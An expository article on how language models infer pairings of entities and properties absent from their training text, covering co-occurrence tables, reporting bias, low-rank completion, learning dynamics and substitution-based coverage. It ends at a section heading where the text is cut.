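# How language models infer combinations of entities and properties they have never seen together

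## Entities, properties and how few of their combinations appear in text

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Given the context "the trout breathes through its", it assigns a probability to every word that could follow, and a good model gives "gills" a high probability and "of" a low one. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English a token is usually a whole word. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how much a neural network can learn from predicting words over a very large body of text. For example, learning that roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers helps a model guess the last word of a sentence about being surrounded by them.

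But training text is finite and can't state everything that is true. It may mention trout in thousands of sentences and gills in thousands of others, but never the two together. Whether a model can still complete the sentence about the trout is one case of a more general question, which is whether a model that has learned about an entity and a property separately can handle them in combination. An entity is any thing, person or kind that text describes. A property is anything one can say of an entity, such as having gills, being counterfeit or speaking French. A pairing is one entity together with one property. An unseen combination is a pairing that doesn't appear in the training text, although its entity and its property each do.

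We can picture the training text as a table with a row for each entity and a column for each property. Each cell contains a count of how often the two appear near each other (their co-occurrence). Linguists have long used a similar table. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, give every word in the vocabulary both a row and a column, and count how often the column word falls within, say, four words of the row word. In their counts from Wikipedia, "pie" falls near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times. Most cells in the full table are zero. The counts below are invented.

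| | feathers | flight | gills | swimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raven | 40 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| crow | 44 | 33 | 1 | 3 |
| salmon | 2 | 1 | 30 | 45 |
| trout | 3 | 1 | | 42 |

The empty cell, trout with gills, is the unseen combination. The counts in the other cells record only that two words appeared near each other. Trout have no feathers, but that cell has a count of 3 because anglers make flies out of feathers and write about trout. The table describes only the text, and a model contains no such table. Training leaves the model with billions of numerical weights, and it takes experiments to find out how those weights behave when the model is asked about an unseen combination.

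### Judging a property and interpreting a phrase

"Does a trout have gills?" is a yes-or-no question about whether a given entity has a given property in the world. "What is a counterfeit scarf?" takes it as given that the scarf is counterfeit, and the hearer has to work out what such a thing would be like and whether it would still be a scarf.

Discussions of new combinations often conflate these two tasks, but they are easy to separate. For example, anyone can understand the phrase "feathered trout" and imagine the animal, even though the judgement that trout have feathers is false.

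An adjective's effect can also depend on the noun it modifies, a difficulty central to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025). A brown cow is anything that is both brown and a cow. This kind of intersection fails for "fake", "counterfeit" and other adjectives that semanticists call privative, meaning that they typically take a thing out of the category the noun names. Most people would say that a fake gun is not a gun, but a counterfeit watch is still a watch, so the adjective alone does not determine whether the thing stays in the category. Adjectives that are not usually privative can also exclude a thing from the category: a homemade cake is a cake, but a homemade cat is presumably not a real cat. The adjective's effect depends on which features matter for membership in the noun's category, and a model that knows which animals have gills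 might know very little about that.

### Recall, analogy and composition

The least interesting way a person or model could fill the empty cell is recall, which means answering from a stored pairing. The empty cell for trout and gills is meant to rule this out, but it may not, because the table counts only particular words. A sentence about "the breathing organs of *Salmo trutta*" would put the same fact in the training text and leave the cell at zero.

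Analogy means answering from stored pairings that resemble the one in question. The trout row looks like the salmon row wherever both have counts, and unlike the raven row. Salmon co-occurs with gills two-thirds as often as with swimming (30 against 45), so one might expect about 28 in the trout cell, two-thirds of 42. The idea behind this is the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s: words that keep similar company tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English readers have never met. After a few sentences in which it turns up sautéed with garlic or served over rice, as spinach and chard do elsewhere, one concludes that it is a leafy green. (How far such guesses can go depends on whether a few hidden attributes of the rows and columns generate the whole table, in which case mathematicians say it has low rank.)

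Analogy works for phrases too. Ross and colleagues describe how it would work for "counterfeit scarf", a phrase that a search of a large web corpus does not find. A scarf is an accessory, like a watch or a purse. Watches and purses remain watches and purses when they are counterfeit, so the same is probably true of scarves. This reasoning does not involve combining the meaning of "counterfeit" with the meaning of "scarf".

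Composition combines something known about the entity with something known about the property. A counterfeit imitates a genuine article to deceive a buyer, usually about who made it. A scarf is a piece of cloth worn around the neck. Deceit about the maker doesn't stop the cloth from being worn that way, so a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. To infer that trout have gills, composition might start from the facts that trout live under water and never surface for air, and that gills take oxygen out of water. This requires no comparison with salmon. A shorter inference uses the category, since trout are fish and fish have gills. This is a borderline case because "fish have gills" is itself a stored pairing, though a much more general one than "trout have gills". It counts as composition here because it joins a fact about trout to a fact about gills without relying on another entity that resembles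 a trout.

All of these routes can end in the same answer, which is the main obstacle to studying them. The encyclopedia entry *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) defines the principle in its usual form, that the meaning of a complex phrase is a function of the meanings of its parts and of how they combine. It distinguishes process compositionality, where a speaker actually carries out the corresponding computation, from outcome compositionality, where the speaker's behaviour only looks as if that had happened. For example, "Better late than never" can be analysed compositionally, but most people probably just remember it. A correct "yes" about trout and gills is evidence of outcome compositionality, but evidence of the process requires a test on which recall and analogy would give a different answer or none.

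A wrong answer is also less informative than it seems, because sound reasoning can produce one. If the table had a row for penguin, with a high count under feathers and nothing under flight, a learner could infer by analogy with ravens and crows that penguins fly. It could reach the same conclusion through the category, because penguins are birds and birds fly. Both inferences make reasonable use of what the learner has, but the conclusion is false because the generalisation behind it has exceptions. *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) studies statements of this type, which linguists call generics. "Birds can fly" holds as a generalisation although penguins and newly hatched birds cannot. The system described in the paper generated some 19,000 cases in which one of about 650 generics holds or fails, and the study found that existing databases of commonsense knowledge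 rarely list the exceptions. Scoring answers against the facts of zoology can therefore penalise a model for reasoning well. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using invented entities, whose facts they control.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related observation to argue that a theory of the mind must explain why certain abilities come together. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas a traveller with a phrase book can learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the linkage between such abilities systematicity, and argued that thought has it as much as speech does. They were criticizing connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, from which today's language models descend. They granted that one can build a network with both abilities. But one can just as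 easily build a network with only the first, so connectionism does not explain why minds always have both. They wanted a mechanism that guarantees the linkage, and the only one they knew of was a system of representations with recombinable parts, where each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs.

Both halves of the argument have since weakened somewhat. A chapter in *The Architecture of Cognition*, written a quarter of a century later, argues that human cognition is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, but that network theories still had to explain the systematicity it does have. Nefdt and Potts restate the idea in distributional terms. If you know what "the kitten sleeps" means, and you know that kittens and puppies are alike in the relevant ways, then you know what "the puppy sleeps" means. They add that such observations do not entail compositionality.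 The restatement reads much like a description of analogy, and a model could satisfy it by swapping similar words. But they also report that large language models seem, in at least some instances, to arrive at a genuinely compositional analysis just from imitating text, which few on either side would have predicted in 1988.

### How full the table gets

Inferring unseen combinations matters because text contains only a small fraction of the possible ones. In *Language use is only sparsely compositional*, Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky (2024) measured this fraction for English adjectives and nouns. They used a grammatical parser to find every adjective that modifies a noun in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (more than 385 million words from 1991 to 2012). This gave 25 million adjective-noun phrases, built from 147,000 adjectives and 469,000 nouns. Those words allow 69 billion different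 pairs, of which the corpus contains 4.4 million, or about one in 16,000.

That fraction is less drastic than it sounds, because 25 million phrases could not cover 69 billion possible adjective-noun pairs even if no phrase were repeated, and a great many of the 147,000 adjectives must be oddities that modify almost nothing. For a fairer baseline, the researchers kept each word's frequency in the corpus but drew adjectives and nouns independently, 25 million times. Many of these draws repeated pairs of common words, but they still produced 8.9 million distinct pairs, with hardly any variation over 100 repetitions. The real corpus has half as many. Each distinct pair occurs 5.7 times on average in the corpus, compared with 2.8 times in the random draws. Small samples and rare words affect both figures alike, so the gap between them reflects how selective people are about which adjective goes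 with which noun.

To put a number on this selectivity, Sathe and colleagues use mutual information, a quantity built from entropies. The entropy *H* of a word choice is, roughly, the number of yes-or-no questions one needs on average to find out which word it was; the formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the words with their probabilities *p*, and the unit is the bit. Mutual information is the entropy of the adjective plus the entropy of the noun, minus the entropy of the pair:

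*I*(*A*;*N*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*N*) − *H*(*A*,*N*)

Suppose the animal table is reduced to two entities, raven and salmon, and two properties, feathers and gills, each appearing in half of all mentions. Identifying the entity takes one yes-or-no question, as does identifying the property. If writers combine them at random, each of the four pairings has probability ¼, so identifying the pair takes two questions and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If ravens appear only with feathers and salmon only with gills, one question identifies both, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In an intermediate case, the two true pairings make up 40 percent of mentions each and the two false ones 10 percent each. The entropy of the pair is then 1.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The mutual information is above zero even though every pairing occurs, because it measures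 uneven use of the pairings as well as missing ones.

For the actual calculation, the researchers kept only the 1,000 most common adjectives and the 1,000 most common nouns, giving a table of a million cells. The entropy was 8.476 bits for the adjective, 9.263 for the noun and 15.327 for the pair, so the mutual information is 2.41 bits. An entropy of *h* bits corresponds to 2^*h* equally likely options. If adjectives and nouns were paired independently, usage would therefore be equivalent to choosing equally among about 219,000 pairs. Actual usage is equivalent to about 41,000, roughly a fifth as many. Still, the corpus fills some 336,000 of the million cells, about a third. The empty cells are very unevenly distributed, and an unseen combination of two common words is rarer and more informative than the figure of one in 16,000 would suggest.

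They ran the same calculation on the probabilities that language models of the time assign to a noun after an adjective. MPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, was slightly more selective than the corpus, at 2.57 bits. The models matched the corpus less closely in which pairs were more likely, and the corpus's probabilities shared at most 26 percent of their variance with any one model's.

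### Why a cell is empty

The trout cell is empty although the pairing is true. In a slightly smaller corpus, the cells for ravens and crows with gills would also have been empty, and those pairings are false. A learner that treats every empty cell as a false pairing gets the trout wrong, while one that ignores empty cells would have no grounds for rejecting the claim that ravens have gills.

A combination can have a count of zero for reasons other than falsehood. Some pairings make no sense, such as "yellow certainty" and "married weapon", which are among the unattested phrases that human raters gave the lowest possible score in a study by Sathe and colleagues. Others are missing by accident. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens not to contain "ruby slippers". Such accidents are normal in small corpora.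 Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows 844 million pairs of adjacent words, so more than 99.8 percent of those pairs must be absent whatever he wrote about. "Lucky grandmother", which raters found perfectly sensible, is presumably also missing from the American corpus by accident.

Writers probably leave out a trout's gills for a different reason. An angler writing for anglers has no need to mention them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, introduced the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. When their program extracted general knowledge from text, it produced the statement that people may have eyes over 900,000 times, and the corresponding statement about spleens fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered"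 occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, and people are late fifteen times as often as they are on time.

One explanation for why text omits obvious facts draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be as informative as the occasion requires and no more. They therefore leave out what the hearer already knows. They mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, or that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Speakers also favor what is interesting, so murder is mentioned disproportionately often. Obvious facts still appear in text indirectly. For example, "both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "the tree had no branches" would be an odd remark if trees generally had none. A learner that can use such hints has more evidence than counts of explicit mentions suggest.

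Early evidence on whether language models can overcome reporting bias was mixed. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models of that time estimated the plausibility of frequent but unspoken actions and properties better than raw counts would, but overestimated very rare ones and so amplified part of the distortion in their training text. Larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) investigates reporting bias as a possible cause of reasoning failures in models that handle both images and text, and asks whether people describing the images need specific instructions to include what they would normally leave out.

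*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (Zhao, 2026) works out how much the absence of a pairing should count against it in grammar, where the puzzle is how learners come to avoid "she explained him the story" when nobody tells them it is wrong. Zhao argues that not hearing an expression is informative to the extent that one would have expected to hear it. If the expression is allowed, the chance θ of hearing it on any one occasion is the probability that the occasion calls for its meaning, multiplied by the probability that the speaker then picks this form over the alternatives. The chance of not hearing an allowed expression on *n* occasions in a row is (1 − θ)^*n*, provided the learner knows θ and the occasions are independent. If the expression is forbidden, that chance is 1. Bayes' rule combines these two likelihoods with the learner's prior to give the probability that the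 expression is forbidden.

The same arithmetic applies to properties. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that trout have gills, then reads 300 passages about trout that never mention gills. If it expects one such passage in a hundred to mention them, the probability of seeing no mention was about 0.05, and the odds fall to 0.44 to 1, a probability of 31 percent. If it expects only one in ten thousand to mention them, because the fact is too obvious to state, the probability of seeing no mention was 0.97, and the learner remains 90 percent confident. The count is zero in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from counts alone which case it is in. Zhao proves that, when the learner is unsure of the local rate of mention, a fixed number of omissions is stronger evidence if they are spread over separate contexts than if they all come from a single persistent one, because one low local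 rate could explain all the omissions in a single context. For example, 300 passages from one fishing magazine that don't mention gills may show only that its contributors are not interested in anatomy.

The analogy with grammar fails in one respect. Writers often deny false pairings, especially when a reader might otherwise believe them, whereas speakers rarely produce a forbidden construction in order to deny it. In real text, the penguin's cell under flight would therefore contain many statements that penguins cannot fly.

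## The theory of filling in missing pairings from shared attributes

The simplest way to turn counts into probabilities is to divide. If "trout" occurs 1,000 times and "gills" follows it 20 times, the estimated probability that "gills" follows "trout" is 2 percent. For a pair that never occurs, the estimate is zero, so a model that relies on raw counts treats every unseen combination as impossible. Engineers who built speech recognisers ran into this problem long before neural language models existed. A recogniser may have to choose between "eat a peach" and "eat a beach" when its training text contained neither.

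A standard method called back-off reserves some probability for unseen word pairs and divides it according to how common the second word is overall. Unseen pairs then no longer get a probability of zero, but the division ignores the first word. If "beach" is more common than "peach" and neither has been seen with "eat", then "eat a beach" gets a higher probability than "eat a peach".

Dagan, Lee and Pereira (1999), in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, divided the reserve by similarity instead. To estimate how likely "gills" is after "trout", their method finds words that keep similar company to "trout" and averages the probability of "gills" after each of them, with more weight on the closer neighbours:

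*P*(gills | trout) = Σ *w*(*e*) · *P*(gills | *e*)

The sum runs over the neighbours *e*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. In the invented counts for four animals, gills make up 30 of the 78 counts for salmon, or 38 percent, and about 1 percent of the counts for each bird, the raven and the crow. With weights of 0.9 for salmon and 0.05 for each bird, the estimate for trout is 35 percent, which the method then scales down to fit the reserve. This is the same kind of analogy as before, but with several neighbours instead of one.

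The researchers took their counts from 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On word pairs missing from these counts, the method lowered perplexity by 20 percent compared with back-off. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. In another test, the program was given a noun and two equally common verbs and had to pick the verb that had really taken the noun as its object. That pairing was absent from the training text. Back-off was right about 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the similarity-based methods did almost 40 percent better.

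An average can only use neighbours that have occurred with the word in question, whereas latent semantic analysis uses the whole table at once. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) presented this method as a theory of how people learn word meanings. The table's rows are words, its columns are passages of text, and each cell records how often the word occurs in the passage. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number per row, one number per column and an overall strength, and its contribution to a cell is the product of that cell's row number, its column number and the strength. Keeping only the strongest patterns gives the closest approximation to the table possible with that many patterns.

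A small example in the paper uses the titles of nine technical memos, five about computer interfaces and four about the mathematics of graphs. The title "Graph minors: A survey" does not contain the word "trees", but the other three graph titles do. When Landauer and Dumais rebuilt the table of words and titles from its two strongest patterns, the cell for "trees" in that title changed from 0 to 0.66. The decomposition treats the empty cell as a real zero to be fitted, but two patterns cannot reproduce both that zero and the regularities elsewhere in the table. The compression also lowered the correct entry for "survey", which does occur in the title, from 1 to 0.42.

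Landauer and Dumais analysed 30,473 passages from an encyclopedia for young students and kept about 300 patterns. Using the resulting word vectors, they got 64.4 percent of the questions right on a multiple-choice synonym test, almost exactly the average for college applicants from non-English-speaking countries. Corrected for guessing, the score was 52.5 percent, compared with 16 percent for the uncompressed table and 13 percent with only two or three patterns. In their simulation of a schoolchild's reading, about three quarters of the words gained from a passage did not appear in it.

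Compression improves the estimates to the extent that a few hidden attributes actually generate the table. Landauer and Dumais illustrate this with a man who estimates the distances between three houses as 5, 5 and 8. If the houses stand along one straight road, the two shorter distances must add up to the longest, so better guesses are 4.5, 4.5 and 9. If the road bends, the same correction makes the estimates worse.

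### A model with binary attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, worked out what follows if they do. Their model describes co-occurrence by comparing it with chance. If *P*(*i*) is the probability of word *i* and *P*(*i*,*j*) the probability that *i* and *j* occur near each other, then the ratio *P*(*i*,*j*) / *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) is 1 for words that ignore each other, above 1 for words that attract each other and below 1 for words that avoid each other. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

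PMI(*i*,*j*) = log [ *P*(*i*,*j*) / *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) ]

In the model, a word is a list of *d* attributes, each with two possible values, such as masculine or feminine, royal or not royal. Each attribute has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values are equally common, an attribute multiplies the ratio by 1 + *s* if the two words agree on it and by 1 − *s* if they differ.

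Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Each term is a constant plus a multiple of the product of the two words' values for that attribute (written as +1 and −1), and the constants combine into one. The PMI table is therefore a sum of at most *d* + 1 rank-one tables, so its rank is at most *d* + 1. With eight attributes, the table covers 256 possible words and has 65,536 cells, but its rank is at most nine.

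Suppose there are only two attributes: whether something belongs to water or land, with strength 0.5, and whether it belongs to animals or plants, with strength 0.2. Gills belong to water and animals, floating leaves to water and plants, feathers to land and animals, and bark to land and plants. The model gives these ratios:

| | gills | floating leaves | feathers | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trout | | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
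| water lily | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| raven | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| oak | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In each complete row, the ratio for gills equals the ratio for floating leaves times the ratio for feathers, divided by the ratio for bark. For the oak, this is 0.6 × 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.4. For the trout, the same rule gives 1.2 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.8. The attributes imply the same value, since trout and gills agree on both attributes (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

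No weighted average of the other rows could produce 1.8, because the largest ratio under gills in those rows is 1.2. The rule works without any other water animal in the table, and it works as well from the oak, which shares neither attribute with the trout, as from the raven. Filling the cell this way counts as composition because the learner works out the attributes of the trout and of gills separately and then combines them, even though it has to infer those attributes from other pairings. If the table included a salmon, copying its ratio would also give 1.8, so the result would not show which method the learner had used.

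### Deleting pairs and getting them back

Programs such as word2vec give every word a vector, called its embedding. Multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives roughly the PMI of the two words. The number of entries in a vector limits how many patterns it can store. Such vectors are known for solving analogies by arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In the attribute model, embeddings of the PMI table give exactly the vector for "queen", because the step from "man" to "woman" changes only one attribute.

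Earlier researchers had found that the arithmetic still works when they remove all sentences that mention kings and queens together. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on counts from Wikipedia, using a standard collection of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as countries with nationalities and adjectives with superlatives. For each family they set the co-occurrence of the matching pairs to zero, and accuracy barely fell. They also deleted the pairs that differ only in one chosen attribute in the model with eight attributes. The analogies remained perfect when the vectors had eight entries, whether that attribute was the strongest or the weakest.

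The deletion does little damage because it removes so few cells, 256 of 65,536 in the model. The strength of the main patterns grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance grows only with the square root of that number, so the deletion affects the patterns less when the vocabulary is larger. However, the deletion also creates weak new patterns. Longer vectors can encode these too, so they reproduce the gaps in the data and the analogies eventually break down, both in the model and on Wikipedia.

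Surviving analogies are only indirect evidence about missing cells, because "king" and "queen" can end up in the right places even if the vectors give a wrong estimate of how often the two words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues tested the missing cells directly in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They deleted all the co-occurrences of one month with another from a Wikipedia table covering 25,000 words. Vectors with 1,000 entries still arranged the months in a circle in calendar order, and their estimates for the deleted cells closely matched the original values.

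The missing information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so how often a month occurs near seasonal words indicates when in the year it falls. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. This is strong evidence that co-occurrence statistics can fill empty cells, but the conditions were favourable because months are common words with thousands of other filled cells in their rows, and the deletion removed only 144 cells out of 625 million.

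### When a cell cannot be recovered

The number of cells a learner needs to see depends on the table's rank. A table with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and rank 10 requires ten numbers for each row and each column, or 20,000 in all. A hundred of these are redundant, because one can rescale and mix the ten patterns without changing any cell, which leaves 10 × (1,000 + 1,000 − 10) = 19,900 free parameters. In general, a learner has to see at least that many cells, about 2 percent of the million, before the others are fixed.

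Sathe and colleagues found about 336,000 filled cells in a table of the 1,000 most common English adjectives and the 1,000 most common nouns. That is 17 times as many as a table of rank 10 requires, but nobody has shown that the rank is 10. If it were 300, the number of patterns that worked best for latent semantic analysis, the table would have 510,000 free parameters, more than the number of filled cells. The table used in latent semantic analysis is too different for a direct comparison, but the example shows that whether there are enough filled cells depends on the rank.

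The filled cells also have to be distributed so that each row and column has enough of them. Suppose a learner already knows the ten numbers for every entity and then reads about a new property in connection with a single entity. The new column has ten unknown numbers and the learner has only one equation, so most of the column is undetermined. If the learner knows only that trout have the property, the property could belong to everything that lives in water, to all animals or to trout alone. Determining the column would take ten entities with sufficiently different attributes. The same holds for a new entity that the text mentions with only one property.

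A learner can't infer some facts however many cells it sees. An invented person's birthplace, for example, may be unrelated to any attribute the person shares with others, so the rest of the table gives no evidence about it. The learner would also miss exceptions such as the flightless penguin if their other attributes are those of flying birds. And a recovered cell is still an estimate of co-occurrence, so the learner would also reproduce the trout's misleading count for feathers.

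### Broad categories before fine ones

When the filled cells do not determine an answer, a neural network still gives one, and its answer depends on how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked this out exactly for a very simple network. Its input names an item, such as a canary, and its output lists the item's properties. A hidden layer between them represents each item as a vector. The network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies values by weights and adds the results. It is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error.

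Saxe and colleagues proved that a network starting from very small weights learns the singular value decomposition's patterns in the item-property table one after another, strongest first. A pattern of strength *s* takes about (τ/*s*) · ln(*s*/ε) to learn, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength. The pattern grows slowly at first, then suddenly. The network learns broad distinctions first because they involve more items and properties, which makes their patterns stronger.

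Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flight for the canary. The pattern common to all four then has a strength of 2.6, the distinction between animals and plants 1.7, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose 1 each. The table below shows the network's output for "salmon can fly" as it learns these patterns. It also shows how strongly the network would extend a new property of salmon to other items if it learned that property at each stage. A value of 1 means that it assigns the property to the other item as strongly as to the salmon.

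| Learned so far | "salmon can fly" | new property, canary | new property, oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| animals versus plants | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| canary versus salmon | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Halfway through training, the network has separated animals from plants but cannot yet distinguish the canary from the salmon, so it assigns both a value of 0.5 for flight. The error disappears once it learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who are convinced that worms have bones, which they can hardly have learned from direct experience. A network without a hidden layer learns all the patterns at about the same pace and never makes such errors.

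The last two columns are property induction, the extension of a property from one entity to similar ones. The network can store the new fact by changing only the weights that lead from the hidden layer to the new property. If the hidden vectors of the salmon and another item are *h*ₛ and *h*ⱼ, the value for the other item is then

*h*ⱼ · *h*ₛ / ‖*h*ₛ‖²

which is larger the more the two vectors point the same way. One observation cannot determine the column, but this way of learning selects one of the many possible columns, namely the one that follows similarity. As training separates the hidden vectors, the projection narrows from everything, to animals, to mostly the salmon itself. Studies of children have found a similar narrowing with age.

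In this theory, the training data mark flight as false for the salmon, which eventually corrects the error. Language models learn from text, which rarely states that salmon cannot fly. If a combination is absent from the text, nothing corrects the value that the broad category suggests, so that value could persist.

### Categories in word vectors and in Gemma

The independent attributes of Korchinski and colleagues fit gender and royalty better than they fit categories, because some distinctions apply only within one category. Only animals can be divided into birds and fish, for example, and only plants into flowers and trees. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied this hierarchical structure using WordNet, a database that links English nouns to the broader categories they belong to. They found that words close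 together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often than chance predicts, and that this excess falls roughly exponentially as the distance between the words in WordNet grows. In their fit for the names of organisms, each further step in the hierarchy reduces the excess to about 29 percent of its previous value.

They then proved what this implies for an idealized hierarchy in which every category splits into two and co-occurrence depends only on distance. The strongest pattern in the word vectors depends only on how general a word is. The next patterns split the hierarchy from the top down. Among organisms, they first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. This order resembles the one in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, but it requires only counts of neighbouring words, not lists of properties.

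Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many small hierarchies sampled from WordNet, each with three levels of splits. They used word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. Gemma has one output vector per token and uses it to score that token as a possible next word. In both models, the main patterns in the vectors matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. Other researchers had proposed that output vectors arrange categories as they do because this lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same arrangement from co-occurrence alone, so it need not be evidence of a special mechanism for categories.

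These results make it plausible that a language model could infer that trout have gills. If the vector for "trout" shares its main components with those of other fish, whatever links fish to gills will tend to apply to trout as well. But none of the theory describes how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns. The proofs cover linear networks and word vectors derived from pair counts, whereas a transformer is nonlinear and predicts each token from everything before it. Nava and Wyart call the extension to transformer training an open challenge. Other research gives some reason to expect a connection, including theoretical work on the tendency of gradient descent to find low-rank solutions in transformers and experiments that recover an invented taxonomy from a model's representations.

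The most important thing the theory leaves out is context. Word2vec uses a single vector for "May" as a month, a verb and a name. Karkada and colleagues show that in a language model, a prompt that makes clear that "May" is a month brings the representations of the months closer to a circle from one layer to the next. Pair counts also leave out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. "Trout have gills" and "trout lack gills" add the same amount to the count for trout and gills, but a language model has to complete the two sentences differently.

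## How much coverage a learner needs if it relies on substitution

A stricter kind of analogy works on whole inputs instead of pair counts. If two fragments have led to the same result in the same context, a learner can swap one for the other in a new context. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) defined this rule exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their definition makes it possible to work out, before training any model, which unseen inputs a learner could answer by substitution and how many examples it would need to cover them all.

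Suppose the training examples are eight questions about animals with their answers:

| | covering | way of moving | breathes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| salmon | scales | swimming | gills |
| trout | scales | swimming | |
| raven | feathers | flying | lungs |

Each input pairs an animal with a question. The fragments "salmon" and "trout" share two contexts, the questions about covering and movement, and have the same answer in both. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training examples and give the same result in every shared context. Salmon and trout are therefore equivalent if *k* is 1 or 2, but not if it is 3. The raven is equivalent to neither, because its answers differ.

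The next step is to draw a graph with a point for every possible input, whether or not it occurs in training. A line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. For example, a line joins the unanswered question about the trout's breathing to the same question about the salmon, which has the answer "gills". The *k*-coverage of the training examples is the set of inputs connected to at least one of them by a path in this graph. A learner that relies on substitution copies answers along these paths. It doesn't need the word "fish", because the hidden category shows up only in the matching answers. It can fill the trout cell if two shared contexts are enough for it, but has no basis for an answer if it requires three.

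Paths can have several steps. If the training examples gave the herring's breathing organ instead of the salmon's, and the herring and salmon had matched on other questions, the answer could pass from herring to salmon to trout, even if the trout and herring had no questions in common.

The number *k* sets how much evidence the learner needs before it treats two entities as equivalent, and a low value can lead to false conclusions. Suppose the only property the learner has seen for both salmon and ravens is that they lay eggs. With *k* = 1, it would treat them as equivalent and conclude that ravens breathe with gills. Substitution gives an answer for any combination within coverage, but the answer is reliable only if *k* is high enough to rule out such coincidences.

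### Training on random mappings

To test whether language models behave this way, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on an invented task. GPT-2 is a transformer design that OpenAI published in 2019. Each input has three tokens from a set of 50. A random table *f*₁ assigns an intermediate token to every pair of first and second tokens, and another random table *f*₂ combines this intermediate token with the third token to give the answer:

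*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

The model sees the three input tokens and the answer, but never the intermediate token. In the animal example, the first two tokens name an entity, the intermediate token is its hidden category, and the third token is the question. There are 2,500 entities in 50 categories, with about 50 in each. The tables are random so that the model can't infer an entity's category from its name, or one category's answers from another's.

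The researchers withheld 30 percent of the entries in each table and drew the training examples from the remaining inputs, about 61,000 of the 125,000 possible. They tested the models on 2,000 new inputs that recombined entries used in training, and on another 2,000 that each required at least one entry absent from training.

With 10,000 training examples, accuracy on each recombined input depended strongly on the evidence for it, measured as the largest *k* for which the input is still inside coverage. The model soon learned to answer inputs with many shared contexts, but its accuracy on inputs with few shared contexts lagged behind even over 50,000 passes through the data. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the training lasted.

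The chance result was inevitable, because no learner can infer a missing entry of a random table. It confirms that the task contains no other clues, but it does not reveal a weakness of transformers. GPT-2's lag on inputs inside coverage is more informative. With 5,000 training examples, a single shared context is enough to connect every recombined test input to a training example, so an ideal learner with *k* = 1 would get them all right. GPT-2 reached near-perfect accuracy only at around 20,000 examples, measured 100 passes after it had learned the training set.

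### Clusters inside the model

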